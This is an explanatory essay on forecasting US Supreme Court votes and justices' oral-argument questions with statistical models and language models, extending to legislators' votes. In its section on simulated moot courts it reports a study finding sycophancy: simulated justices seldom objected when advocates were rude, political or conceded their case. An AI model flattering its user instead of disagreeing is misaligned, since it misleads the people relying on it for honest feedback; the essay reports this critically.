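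The justices' votes are not independent, because they read the same briefs and a flaw in the petitioner's argument that the model missed could move several of them together. If all nine always voted the same way, the probability of reversal would fall to 0.70, the same as for a single justice. Stiglitz assumes the votes are partly correlated. Each trial of the simulation draws one random shock shared by all the justices and a separate one for each justice. The two shocks together determine each justice's vote, without changing that justice's overall probability of voting to reverse. (Statisticians call this a one-factor Gaussian copula.) If the shared shock accounts for half of the variation and each justice has a 0.70 probability of voting to reverse, the probability of reversal is about 0.75. Stiglitz set the strength of the shared shock using validation data, cases set aside for tuning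 a model.

The method of combining the justices' predicted votes can change the forecast outcome as well as the confidence in it. If four justices are certain to reverse and the other five each have a 0.4 probability of doing so, counting each justice's more likely vote gives a five-to-four affirmance. But reversal needs only one of those five votes. The probability of getting at least one is 0.92 if the five vote independently and 0.40 if they always vote together.

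### The test on October Term 2024

The Experience Model correctly predicted 74 percent of votes and 82 percent of cases in OT2024. For comparison, Stiglitz tested two older models on the same term. He retrained the random forest of Katz, Bommarito and Blackman on about 80,000 votes since 1946, and a simplified version of the 2002 contest model on cases since 2010.

| Forecaster, OT2024 | Votes correct (%) | Cases correct (%) |
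|---|---|---|
| Experience Model | 74 | 82 |
| Experience Model without oral argument | 70 | 71 |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | about 80 | 76 |
| Katz random forest, rerun | 68 | 75 |
| Katz random forest, using only facts known at argument | 68 | 73 |
| 2002 contest model, rerun | 68 | 72 |
| Always predicting reversal | 65 | 73 |

The case score and the vote score are each nine points above their benchmarks, although the case score is much higher. The benchmarks differ because of dissents. When the Court reverses six to three, the case counts as a reversal, but three of the votes count as affirmances.

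The model's lead on cases is small. It predicted 46 of the 56 cases correctly, while always predicting "reverse" would have been right in the 41 cases the Court reversed. The two forecasts differed only in the nine cases where the model predicted an affirmance, and the model was right in seven of those. Coin tosses would get at least seven of nine right about 9 percent of the time. The 95 percent interval around the model's score runs from roughly 70 to 90 percent, which includes every other case score in the table.

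The model's lead over the human crowd is smaller still. Stiglitz breaks down 54 of the cases by the margin of the vote, and his percentages imply that the model was right in 44 of them and the crowd in 42. The crowd was clearly more accurate on individual votes. It also had more information, since players could revise their predictions until the decision came out.

The crowd may be a weaker benchmark than it used to be. Josh Blackman, who founded FantasySCOTUS, wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026) that he keeps the league going mostly as a novelty. Interest has faded, partly, he thinks, because the Court's votes have become more predictable. He also wrote that AI "has completely obliterated all of our work" and that an AI agent would far outdo the algorithm he helped to build, but he gave no figures. In OT2024 the Experience Model beat that algorithm by six points on votes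 and seven on cases, a real improvement on votes but an uncertain one on cases.

The model's probabilities are more informative than its yes-or-no answers. Its Brier score for cases was 0.16. A forecaster who gave every case a 73 percent chance of reversal would have done worse, at about 0.20, and nobody could have known in advance to use that figure. When the cases were sorted into three bands, the model's stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of nine percentage points, compared with six for votes. Whenever the model was at least 75 percent confident about a case, it was right. That record is encouraging, but it probably covers only about a quarter of the term, or perhaps fourteen cases, judging from how Stiglitz describes the spread of the probabilities.

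### Missed affirmances

In eight of the ten cases the model got wrong, it predicted a reversal and the Court affirmed. It correctly predicted only one of the six unanimous affirmances and neither of the two five-to-four affirmances. Stiglitz thinks that the model predicted reversal, the more common outcome, when it had little information to distinguish a case. That is a sensible way to maximise accuracy, but it makes the model least useful to a lawyer defending a lower court's ruling, who most needs to know when the Court will affirm.

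(The count of unanimous affirmances does not quite agree with his breakdown by margin. Five misses in 23 unanimous decisions would mean 78 percent accuracy, and he reports 87. The overall tilt towards reversal is clear from the other figures.)

The model's probabilities of reversal averaged about 0.65 across the cases, below the 73 percent that the Court actually reversed. The model overpredicted reversal only when each probability was converted to a single outcome, so that 0.55 counted as "reverse". Counted this way, it predicted reversal in 84 percent of cases.

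The model correctly predicted 89 percent of six-to-three decisions, 75 percent of five-to-four decisions and 60 percent of seven-to-two decisions, so closer decisions were not always harder to predict. The crowd's results were similar, at 89, 75 and 50 percent. Many of the six-to-three decisions split the six conservative justices from the three liberals, and a forecaster who recognises such a case needs little else to predict the result. This probably also explains why the model correctly predicted 90 percent of the decisions issued in June. The Court tends to leave its most controversial cases until then, and the justices often divide along familiar lines in those cases. The model did worst on criminal procedure, where it predicted six of ten cases correctly.

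### Differences between justices

The model was most accurate for the two most liberal justices, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, and least accurate for Alito. Stiglitz reports accuracy, precision and recall for each justice, and from these we can calculate how often each one voted to reverse. That gives a separate base-rate benchmark for each justice, and the model's results look considerably different when compared with these benchmarks.

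| Justice | Model correct (%) | Always predicting reversal (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotomayor | 86 | 68 | 18 |
| Gorsuch | 70 | 55 | 15 |
| Jackson | 86 | 71 | 14 |
| Alito | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Thomas | 70 | 59 | 11 |
| Kagan | 71 | 66 | 5 |
| Roberts | 77 | 73 | 4 |
| Barrett | 70 | 66 | 4 |
| Kavanaugh | 74 | 74 | 0 |

Gains are rounded separately from the two scores.

The model predicted Brett Kavanaugh's votes more accurately than Neil Gorsuch's only because Kavanaugh voted to reverse much more often. It did no better than the base rate for Kavanaugh but far better for Gorsuch. Its gains over the base rate were smallest for Kavanaugh, John Roberts and Amy Coney Barrett, the conservatives nearest the middle of the Court, whose votes often decide the outcome. The experts in the 2002 contest also had trouble predicting Sandra Day O'Connor's votes.

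Each row covers fewer than sixty votes, so small differences mean little. Stiglitz finds that accuracy in predicting Sotomayor's votes differs by more than chance from accuracy for Alito, Barrett, Thomas and Gorsuch, but not from accuracy for Kagan. The rankings also may not last, since Alito was the easiest justice to predict for Hamilton's system and the hardest for the Experience Model.

Stiglitz suggests that the liberals are easy to predict because they are in the minority. The conservative majority largely controls which cases the Court hears, so many of the hard ones divide the conservatives. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*, for example, Kavanaugh wrote that a party challenging the agency had no right to judicial review, while Alito and Thomas dissented and would have ruled against the agency. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, Alito and Thomas voted to uphold a Texas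 law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. Both have often used the First Amendment against regulation, and the model had predicted that they would vote to strike the law down.

The gains in the table cannot be attributed to information about particular justices, because Stiglitz did not compare the model with one given only each justice's ideological wing. There is reason to expect that names would help. Gorsuch and Kavanaugh went to the same high school, clerked for the same justice in the same term, and were appointed by the same president. Yet they were on the same side in only half of the closely divided cases in 2025, according to Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court*. A forecaster who predicted the same vote for both because they are conservatives would have been wrong about one of them in the other half.

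### The contribution of oral argument

Stiglitz trained a second version of the model without information from oral argument to measure how much that information helped. Vote accuracy fell from 74 to 70 percent and case accuracy from 82 to 71 percent. The second version was right in 40 of the 56 cases, one fewer than if it had always predicted reversal, and correctly predicted only three of the fifteen affirmances. The model's advantage on cases therefore depended entirely on oral argument, although the second version was still five points more accurate than the base rate on votes.

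Roberts had noticed the value of this information two decades earlier. In an article from around the time he became chief justice, he looked at 28 cases and found that the side that got more questions lost 86 percent of the time.

Adding transcripts of oral argument raised the model's accuracy by ten points or more for Sotomayor, Jackson and Gorsuch, but barely changed it for Kavanaugh, Barrett, Thomas and Alito. Without the transcripts, the model got only about 55 percent of Gorsuch's votes right, the same as his base rate. The three justices whose predictions improved most with the transcripts also have the largest gains in the table above, so much of the model's success with them came from their reactions to the case. The eleven-point gains for Thomas and Alito must have come from the case file and their past votes.

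Stiglitz offers two explanations. Some justices may give away more in their questions, and some may have views too complicated to infer from the basic features of a case. He thinks the first applies to Sotomayor and Jackson, whose votes were about as predictable as most without the transcripts, and the second to Gorsuch.

A lawyer deciding whether to appeal, or a company planning around a future ruling, needs a forecast long before the justices ask any questions, so the relevant scores for them are the 70 and 71 percent rather than the 82 percent.

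### General-purpose models

Most people who want a forecast will ask a general chatbot instead of training a model. Stillwell and Harrington tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on the 2025–26 term. All four came out before the term's first arguments in October 2025, so their original training could not have included the decisions.

The models predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court resolved on narrow, technical grounds. This mistake is easy to make because cases that divide the justices attract the most writing. Ideological splits are a minority of the Court's decisions. Of the 54 cases from October Term 2024 that Stiglitz sorted by margin, 23 were unanimous and only nine were decided six to three.

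Vote-level accuracy can hide the problem, because a forecast of a six-to-three reversal still gets six of the nine votes right when the Court reverses unanimously. Stillwell and Harrington conclude that the usual metrics overstated the models' predictive ability.

The Experience Model made some similar errors. It predicted reversal in *TikTok v. Garland*, a prominent case about a law that could ban the app, and in *Royal Canin v. Wullschleger*, where the justices avoided a potentially political question by deciding which court had jurisdiction. The Court unanimously affirmed in both cases.

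AI did better in a small test on a single case, *Chatrie v. United States*, in which police had used a warrant to obtain location data for phones near a crime. Before the Court ruled, an article in the National Law Review published forecasts from three AI products for lawyers, CoCounsel, Harvey and Protégé, which had been given the case materials after the oral argument. All three predicted a reversal in Chatrie's favour, two by five to four and one by seven to two. The Associated Press had reported that the justices seemed inclined to let police use such warrants. As Feldman recounts, the Court ruled by six to three that obtaining the data was a search, as Chatrie had argued. The products correctly predicted the direction of the ruling but not the margin. One case proves very little, since reversal was the more likely outcome anyway and three products given the same documents may make the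 same errors.

*The Economist* has run a larger public trial with a system called SCOTUSbot. It first asked language models about headline cases from the 2024–25 term, then added several cases from the following term. Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* invited human forecasters to compete on those later cases until July 2026. Live forecasts are made before the Court rules, so they cannot benefit from hindsight. But headline cases are an unusual sample, and a score on them would not be comparable with one for a full term. They include both the predictable ideological splits on which the Experience Model did well and the cases in which the Court avoided the main question on technical grounds, which the four chatbots failed to predict.

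General models scored highest on an earlier term, OT2023. Stiglitz cites a 2026 study by Amit Haim and colleagues, *LLMs as Court SuperForecasters?*, in which several models correctly predicted 76 to 82 percent of that term's cases. The models received instructions but no extra training on the Court. The best of them matched the Experience Model's score on OT2024 but did slightly worse than the human crowd that term. Every OT2023 decision was public by early July 2024, though, so leakage is possible for any model trained on later text.

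### Recall, and profiles of a justice's reasoning

An experiment published in October 2026 shows how much a model can remember. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a summary of the facts of each of 110 past Supreme Court cases, along with the main legal question, phrased as a yes-or-no question. The models received no information about any judge, yet their answers matched the Court's 91 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for always giving the more common answer.

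Zheng and colleagues attribute the high figure to recall. Forecasting skill is a poor explanation, because every case had a dissent and the models did better without briefs or transcripts than the Experience Model did with both. The summaries were written after the decisions, so they may also have hinted at the results.

The experiment mainly tested whether a model could predict a justice's votes from their legal philosophy alone. Language models first read each justice's earlier opinions and rated them on fourteen scales. One scale runs from following the text of a law to following its purpose, and another from strict rules to practical consequences. The researchers averaged the ratings into a profile of each justice, then gave a model the profile without the justice's name and asked how that judge would answer the legal question.

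Each case appeared twice, once with the profile of the justice who wrote the majority opinion and once with the profile of the justice who wrote the dissent. Because the two justices reached opposite answers, a model that ignored the profile and gave the same answer both times would be right exactly half the time, however well it remembered the case. To score above 50 percent, a model has to tell the two justices apart.

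The models averaged 62 percent accuracy, ranging from 52 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna to 71 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash. An average of 62 percent means that the models got both justices in a case right about 23 percentage points more often than they got both wrong. The profile raised accuracy on dissenters from 9 to 41 percent and lowered it on majority authors from 91 to 83 percent. Even with the profile, the models usually gave the Court's answer for dissenters, probably because the remembered result outweighed the description of the judge.

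These figures can't be compared with scores for a whole term, because the cases were all divided, half of the target votes were dissents, and the benchmark was 50 percent by design. The design has one advantage over the Experience Model's test, which is that a model can't raise its score by remembering the outcome or relying on how often the Court reverses.

The twelve-point gain still combines what is specific to a justice with what that justice shares with a political group. One of the fourteen scales runs from conservative to liberal, and a model could predict many divided cases correctly from that scale alone. When Zheng and colleagues removed it, the gain fell only from about 12 points to 10. But several of the remaining scales also track politics, such as whether the law should treat groups differently to correct disadvantage. Measuring the person-specific gain would require a comparison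 with the average profile of the justice's ideological wing. The researchers acknowledge that a model might also identify a justice from the profile, and it could then use information about that person from its training data.

### Newer models and the current term

Stronger models have since replaced all those used in the full-term tests, which were Llama 3.1, from 2024, and the four chatbots from 2025 that Stillwell and Harrington tested. General forecasting has also improved quickly. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard forecasting questions, and that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised ones. Some of that progress probably carries over to predicting the Court's votes. Better reasoning might especially help with the technical cases in which older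 models expected a political split, but it can't supply information that the justices have not yet revealed.

Stiglitz has posted live forecasts for OT2025 from a version of his model, which will provide a second term of evidence. The next term began hearing arguments on October 5, 2026, according to Bomboy (2026), in *The Supreme Court in Review*. For that term, the website Supreme Court Report estimates the chance that the justices will agree to hear each pending petition. It recently gave one petition a 72 percent chance, against a base rate of 4.1 percent. These estimates don't predict how any justice will vote. The newer models' vote predictions can't be scored for the full term until the Court finishes its work in summer 2027.

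## Simulating the questions a justice will ask

A justice's questions at oral argument are harder to forecast in a way that can be scored than a vote, which either affirms or reverses. At almost any moment a justice could reasonably ask about the wording of a statute, an earlier case or the consequences of a ruling, and could phrase each question in many ways. Scoring a simulated question by its wording would therefore penalize a good paraphrase, while scoring it only by topic would give credit for a question that any lawyer could have guessed.

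Lawyers want these forecasts mostly so they can practice answering the difficult questions beforehand. Before a Supreme Court argument, they often rehearse in a moot court, where colleagues or hired former judges play the justices. Georgetown Law's *Moot Court Program* held one for every case the justices heard on the merits last term. Questions at the real argument also help to forecast votes, as the Experience Model's results showed.

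### Writing a justice's next remark

Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, tested whether language models could provide this practice. The researchers, from Princeton and Stanford, took the transcripts of 62 Supreme Court cases and divided them into 168 sections, each starting with a different advocate's opening statement. (The main text dates the cases to the first half of 2024, but the appendix gives the 2024–25 session, which fits the examples in the paper.)

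For each test item, a simulator received the facts of the case, the legal question, the argument so far and the name of the justice who spoke next. It then had to write that justice's remark. This is easier than simulating a whole hearing, because the simulator didn't have to predict who would speak or when.

Some simulators were ordinary language models with a prompt. The simplest prompt told the model to act as the named justice. A fuller version added a short hand-written profile, which described Elena Kagan, for example, as a pragmatist with centrist leanings. Another said the justice was judging a student moot court final and told the model to attack even the smallest logical errors. The researchers also built three agents, which could take up to ten steps to reason, search the case filings and related web pages, or look up the justice's voting record before answering. Those web pages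 may have included reports of the argument, which would have shown the agents some of the questions the justices actually asked.

Zhang and colleagues used twenty measures in two layers because no single score would be enough. One layer assessed whether a simulated justice behaved like a justice (realism), and the other assessed whether the questions would prepare an advocate for the real argument (usefulness).

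### Convincing questions and missing objections

To measure realism, law students and graduate researchers read an argument up to a certain point, then saw two possible next remarks and chose the more realistic one. The real remark was among the candidates. Each source of remarks took part in 152 comparisons, and its score was

(wins + ½ × ties) ÷ 152

The agent that used Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 56 percent. The justices' own words scored 41 percent, behind four of the eight simulators. (The average was about 42 percent rather than 50, because neither side scored when a rater thought both remarks were bad.)

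Raters seem to have rewarded remarks that sounded like a typical hard question. This would favor the simulators over real justices, because the simulators were prompted to probe the advocate's case, while justices also make procedural remarks and deal with logistics. None of the raters had argued before an appellate court. They also didn't have to say which justice a remark sounded like, so a high score is poor evidence that a model could imitate Samuel Alito in particular.

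The researchers then tested the simulators with 150 statements, written by GPT-4o, that should annoy any judge. In 50 the advocate was rude, in 50 the advocate made a political remark at odds with the justice's known views, and in 50 the advocate conceded much of their own case. Even the best simulators objected to rudeness less than 40 percent of the time, and to political remarks and concessions less than 10 percent of the time each. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to please its user at the expense of accuracy or useful disagreement.

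The result for switching sides may understate how well the simulators did. Another language model decided which replies counted as objections, and one of the paper's examples of a failure is debatable. In it, the simulated justice restates the position the government's lawyer had held "until a moment ago" and asks, "Is that still your position?" A real justice might well respond to a sudden concession that way. The classifier also checked all 150 statements for all three kinds of misconduct. If the percentages are out of all 150, they understate how often the simulators objected when an advocate did switch sides.

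Sycophancy can't be the whole explanation either, because the simulators readily challenged bad reasoning. On a separate set of 176 statements with planted fallacies, the best models detected more than 80 percent of the errors in seven of ten categories, though all of them did poorly on misused numbers and unrepresentative samples. When one advocate claimed that an employee from a majority group would "always" face discrimination, the Gemini agent playing Alito replied, "Counsel, that's a rather breathtaking statement," and asked whether every future employment decision would be discriminatory. The simulated questions were also more hostile on average than the real ones. The models may have been good at attacking an argument but poor at detecting when an advocate had stopped making it.

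### Covering the issues

An advocate would probably forgive an unrealistic question if it raised the right issue. To test whether the simulators raised the right issues, the researchers chose 30 sections at random and had GPT-4o list the legal issues that came up in the real argument. Each simulator then responded to the opening statement three times as each of the nine justices, producing 27 questions per section. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, checked which of the listed issues those questions covered.

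A question met the broad standard if it touched on some aspect of an issue, and the narrow standard only if it addressed every part. One issue in a tax case, *Commissioner of Internal Revenue v. Zuch*, was whether decisions by the tax agency's appeals office are formal and binding or informal and without later legal effect. A simulated justice asked why the taxpayer couldn't appeal part of such a decision. That question met the broad standard, since an appeal makes sense only if the decision has some legal force, but not the narrow one, because it didn't ask directly whether the decision was formal or informal.

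Five of the eight simulators covered more than 60 percent of the issues by the broad standard, but none covered more than 41 percent by the narrow one. The narrow standard is strict, and many real questions would probably fail it too. But the broad standard is generous, because a simulator had 27 chances to touch on each issue and lost nothing for questions that nobody asked. In the terms used for vote forecasts, the test measured recall but not precision, and an advocate with a week to prepare has reason to care about both.

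The grading adds some doubt because gpt-oss-120b judged coverage and was also one of the models tested. With a simple prompt, it ranked first on broad coverage. Human raters put its questions near the bottom for realism, partly because it often mistook which side the advocate was on.

The coverage test also doesn't check whether the right simulated justice raised an issue. If Amy Coney Barrett raised a point at the real argument and only the simulated Clarence Thomas raised it, the simulator still got credit. The experiment therefore can't measure person-specific gain. GPT-4o gave John Roberts more neutral questions than Alito, which matches earlier findings about their styles and hints that the model captured some differences between them. But adding the hand-written profiles made no noticeable difference to tone. The plain prompt already named the justice, so the models could have drawn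 on what they had learned in training about these nine well-documented people.

### Too few kinds of question

Real justices also varied their questions more than the simulators did. Zhang and colleagues sorted both sets of remarks by purpose under three classifications and compared the mixes using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each mix is from the average of the two and is zero when they are identical. Under every classification, most of the simulators' questions fell into one or two categories. The simulators mainly criticised the advocate's position or asked about its implications, and they rarely produced the kind of remarks that justices aim at one another.

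Which simulator did best depended on how the questions were classified. Under a scheme from LegalBench, a set of tests of legal reasoning, the gpt-oss-120b agent's mix of question types was the closest to the real one, with a divergence of 0.036. Under categories from a Stetson University guide to oral argument, its mix was the furthest from the real one, with a divergence of 0.189. A developer could make the same system look excellent or poor by reporting only one of these figures.

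The shortage of hypotheticals is a more serious problem. A justice who doubts a proposed rule will often invent a case at its edge and ask whether the rule would apply, as Stephen Breyer was famous for doing. The original paper found some hypotheticals among the simulated questions, but *Facts & Fictions*, a June 2026 summary by Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, reports that the simulators almost never asked them. Asking a good hypothetical requires working out where the advocate's rule stops and inventing facts just beyond that point. An advocate who prepared only with these simulators would get little practice defending that boundary.

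All the models in the experiment are now old. Newer ones may generate better hypotheticals or detect a change of sides more often, but nobody has published a comparable test of them.

### Neal Katyal and the tariff case

The best-known use of such a tool was in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, a challenge to the tariffs President Trump had imposed under a 1977 emergency-powers law. Neal Katyal, a former acting solicitor general who had argued before the Supreme Court more than fifty times, argued against the tariffs in November 2025. The Court ruled six to three in February 2026 that they were illegal. In a TED Talk that May, Katyal revealed that he had practised with a system built by Harvey, the legal AI company whose product later forecast the ruling in *Chatrie*.

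Katyal said he had trained the system on every question the justices had asked in 25 years and on all their opinions. In a post reproduced in *Supremely Cringe* (Lat, 2026), he wrote that the system had predicted many of the questions, "sometimes almost word for word." Katyal told Lat that he had no financial relationship with Harvey and was a paying customer.

On stage, Katyal showed questions the system had predicted from Neil Gorsuch about the taxing power, from Brett Kavanaugh about the difference between tariffs and embargoes, and from Barrett about licence fees. He put the licence-fee prediction beside Barrett's actual words and called it "almost verbatim." He also said the system had predicted Barrett's concern about refunds, much of Gorsuch's separate opinion, and an "escape route" by which Roberts could rule against the president while protecting the Court as an institution.

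Josh Blackman, the founder of FantasySCOTUS, had attended the argument and was unimpressed. In Reason's *Let's Talk about Neal Katyal's TED Talk*, an annotated transcript, he pointed out that the entire case was about the taxing power. He thought the prediction for Kavanaugh was closer but still not very surprising. His complaint, as Zhang and colleagues summarise it, was that many outputs matched the real questions only in topic. They compare this with the gap between broad and narrow coverage in their own experiment. The comparison is apt, because general models with no special training on the justices had touched on most of the issues in an argument. A few matches on the central issues of a famous case are therefore about what one would expect.

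Katyal did struggle with some of the justices' questions. When Gorsuch asked about the constitutional clause on commerce with Indian tribes, Katyal replied that he didn't know that he had a position on it. At another point Gorsuch told him, "Well, you're not answering my question, though, Mr. Katyal." Katyal had trouble even with Barrett's licence question, which the system had predicted a month earlier. Blackman recalls that Katyal asked her to repeat it and then had to clarify his answer.

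### Missing information about the predictions

The matches that Katyal showed can't establish how accurate the system was. Greil, a University of Texas law professor who has built his own tool for preparing appellate arguments, asked how many questions the system had predicted in all, how many it had assigned to each justice and how many had come close. If the justices asked 20 of the predicted questions, the slides would look the same whether the system had produced 40 or 2,000. Twenty out of 40 would be an impressive forecast, but with 2,000 questions an advocate would have had little idea which to prepare for.

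It is also unclear how the system worked. Greil estimates that 25 years of opinions and transcripts come to about 120 million tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads. The larger models he considered could take in only about a million at once. Harvey could have had the system search an archive for relevant passages, or used the archive to adjust the model, which is what "trained" normally means. A search may turn up a striking example of Barrett asking about licences without showing how often she raises the subject. Harvey described the product, Harvey Moot, in a post after the talk but gave no accuracy figures. The company said that another lawyer had used the product for *Pung v. Isabella County* and that it planned to offer Harvey Moot to law schools.

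It is also unclear how much the system relied on the justices' records. The government filed its opening brief before the system predicted the licence question in early October, and both that brief and the lower court's opinion discussed *Algonquin*, the precedent behind the licence-fee issue. A model that had read only the case documents might have made the same prediction. Forms of the word "license" came up more than a hundred times at the argument, from several justices, so naming Barrett may have been less impressive than it seemed. As for the escape route, Greil notes that Roberts's opinion closely tracked one by a district judge in the same litigation.

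For a fair test, Katyal's team would have had to seal the full list of predicted questions before the argument. Independent lawyers could then have compared it with the transcript and with a list from a human moot court. They could also have swapped the justices' names on the list to see whether the matches became worse. If the matches were just as good after the swap, the system would have been predicting questions about tariffs rather than questions from particular justices.

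The win is almost no evidence that the tool was useful. Blackman says that betting markets had favoured the challengers by two to one, which implies a 67 percent chance of winning. Even if a useful tool would have raised that to 75 percent, which is a generous assumption, a win would be only about 1.1 times as likely with a useful tool as with a useless one (0.75 ÷ 0.67). Someone who had thought the two equally probable should move from 50 percent to about 53 percent confidence that the tool was useful. Several elite law firms and dozens of outside briefs also contributed to the case. Bloomberg Law's *Katyal's Boast of AI Role in Tariff Win Draws Swift Blowback* (2026) quotes Mitu Gulati, a law professor who studies the Court and saw some promise in the tool, as saying it was "hard to imagine oral argument changed anybody's vote."

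### An AI advocate

Adam Unikowsky, another Supreme Court lawyer, used AI to play the advocate instead of the justices. He argued *Williams v. Reed* in October 2024, and the following summer he gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs, the main precedents and some advice on oral advocacy, then had it answer the questions the justices had asked him. In *Automating oral argument*, he describes turning the answers into speech with a synthetic voice and splicing them into the Court's recording. He concluded that a "robot lawyer" would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate, and that Claude had made some clever arguments he hadn't thought of.

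*An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) describes the result as striking but notes that the audio needed substantial editing and that Claude sometimes missed the point of a question. The larger weakness is that the justices were responding to Unikowsky, not to Claude. He left out a couple of questions that no longer made sense after Claude's answers, and no justice could follow up on anything Claude had said. The experiment shows that a model can answer hard questions fluently, but not that its answers would hold up if nine justices probed them for weaknesses. Testing that would require real judges or a simulator that can detect when an advocate changes position.

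The justices seem to have heard about the experiment. When Unikowsky argued the arbitration case *Jules v. Andre Balazs Properties* in 2026, Alito asked him, "do you think we should ask Claude to decide this case?" The courtroom laughed, and Unikowsky said no. Blackman wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy that many lawyers already seem to use AI to generate practice questions, and that the joke would make them more reluctant to admit it. If he is right, the public will hear mainly from lawyers who used these tools and won.

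## Predicting legislators, central bankers and heads of government

Officials outside the courts differ greatly in how much evidence they leave about their decisions. A member of the US House of Representatives casts hundreds of recorded votes a year. The Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates holds eight scheduled meetings a year, and its members rarely dissent. A head of government may decide only once whether to invade a neighbour, and historians may wait decades to learn why. Researchers can therefore test forecasts thoroughly for legislators, only roughly for central bankers, and hardly at all for heads of government.

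### Fitting past roll calls

A roll call is a vote that records how each member voted. In 1985 the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal introduced NOMINATE, which uses roll calls to place legislators and the two possible outcomes of each vote on one line, much as Martin and Quinn later did for the Supreme Court. In the method's simplest form, a legislator at distance d from an outcome values it at

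value = β × exp(−d²/2) + noise

and votes for the outcome with the higher value. The number β sets how much distance matters compared with the noise.

This curve is bell-shaped, so it flattens far from the legislator. Suppose one member is 0.5 from the "yes" outcome and 1.5 from the "no" outcome. Before β is applied, this member values the outcomes at 0.88 and 0.32, a clear preference. A member further out on the same side, 3 from one outcome and 4 from the other, values them at 0.011 and 0.0003 and barely cares which wins. With Martin and Quinn's squared distances, the second member would be more certain than the first.

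A computer finds these numbers by keeping the bills' numbers fixed and looking for the legislators' positions that best explain the votes. It then keeps the legislators' positions fixed, adjusts the bills' numbers, and repeats both steps until the numbers barely change.

Ideal point models can fit legislators' votes very well. *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model* (2012) describes a bill on which one such model matched 377 of 408 votes, or 92 percent. Like Martin and Quinn's figures, though, this one covers votes used to fit the model. Gerrish (2011) pointed out in *Machine Learning for Predicting Legislative Votes* that models of this kind had until recently been unable to predict votes on entirely new bills.

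Lopsided votes also make a fit look better than it is. Poole and Rosenthal therefore report how far their model reduces the errors of someone who assumes that everyone votes with the majority:

reduction in error = (minority votes − model's errors) ÷ minority votes

If 200 of the 408 members had been in the minority, 31 errors would be a reduction of 85 percent. If only 40 had been in the minority, the reduction would be 23 percent, although the model would still have matched 92 percent of the votes.

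A model that places legislators on a single left–right line separates Democrats from Republicans well but poorly predicts members such as Ron Paul, a Texas Republican, and Dennis Kucinich, an Ohio Democrat, whose views were consistent but did not fit that pattern. The 2012 model lets a member's position vary by issue, which captures some of these individual differences.

### Votes on new bills

Predicting the votes on a new bill requires placing it on the line before anyone votes. Gerrish and Blei did this from the bill's wording in *Predicting Legislative Roll Calls from Text* (2011). They combined ideal points with a topic model, which identifies themes from words that tend to appear together. The model estimates a new bill's position from its themes, then uses that position and the legislators' known positions to predict the votes. Gerrish and Blei tested the method on twelve years of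 legislative data.

A bill's wording alone doesn't reliably predict votes when control of Congress changes, since a bill about health insurance may expand coverage under one majority and cut it under the next. Knowing who sponsored the bill helps, as does knowing who funds the legislators. Lalisse combined text with data on each legislator's campaign donors and predicted more than 90 percent of individual votes. He found that the donor data carried information beyond party membership.

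That comparison with party is essential because a forecaster who knows only how each party will vote can already predict how most members of Congress will vote. Studies that use language models often omit this comparison.

### Simulated members of Congress

In *Political Actor Agent*, Li, Gong and Jiang (2024) had a language model play 432 members of the House of Representatives. Each simulated member's profile contained biographical facts, a description of the district, bills the member had sponsored and 20 past votes. For each bill, the model considered what the member thought best, what voters wanted and what party leaders wanted. The simulated leaders voted first, and the other members learned of those votes before deciding.

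With GPT-4o-mini, the system predicted about 92 percent of later votes correctly, compared with 81 to 87 percent for older methods given the same small amount of training data. Li and colleagues did not report how accurate it would be to assume that legislators vote with their party, so we can't tell how much of the system's accuracy came from information about individuals.

Their other tests give some clues. Accuracy fell only to 91 percent when they replaced members' names and bill numbers with random numbers, and to 90 percent when they swapped the names of members with opposing views. The model was therefore using the profiles more than its memory of famous politicians. Removing the biographical facts, which included party, cut accuracy to 83 percent, and removing past votes had nearly the same effect. Without the leaders' votes it was 81 percent. Much of the system's success probably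 came from working out the party line and applying it. (The profiles also drew on Wikipedia pages from March 2024, which may describe events later than some of the votes.)

Helm, Chen and colleagues (2025) included a party benchmark in *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*. They gave a small Llama model each member's old posts on Twitter, now X, and had it write new posts answering 20 questions about a bill. They converted the new posts into numbers and predicted each member's vote from the votes of the members whose simulated posts were most similar. Median accuracy across 13 bills was 87 percent, compared with 62 percent when they used the members' real old posts, so the language model improved the predictions.

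The method has to know how other members voted on a bill, so it cannot forecast votes on a new one. The party benchmark also used other members' votes, assigning each member the vote most common among party colleagues. It sometimes did better than the twins, as on the American Rescue Plan, the large pandemic spending law of 2021. Helm and colleagues suggest that some Republicans may have liked parts of the law but voted against it out of party loyalty.

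The method is potentially more useful for finding likely defectors, whom a party benchmark can never identify. When the House had voted on a bill and the Senate had not, the researchers gave each senator a "flip score", which was higher the closer the senator's simulated posts were to those of a House colleague who had broken with the party. Senators with higher scores crossed party lines more often. However, the test covered only four bills, and lobbyists, whom the researchers mention as possible users, would want results from many more.

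### Parties in the European Parliament

The European Parliament allows a finer comparison because its members belong to both a national party and a larger European group, which sometimes disagree. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) used language models to simulate 710 members in 47 votes from 2024. The models were given anonymised speeches from each group's representative, then prompted to vote as each member.

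The best model had an F1 score of 0.793, averaged over the three possible votes and weighted by how common each was. Always predicting a vote in favour scored 0.666. The model almost never predicted an abstention, which members often use to avoid choosing between their national party and their European group.

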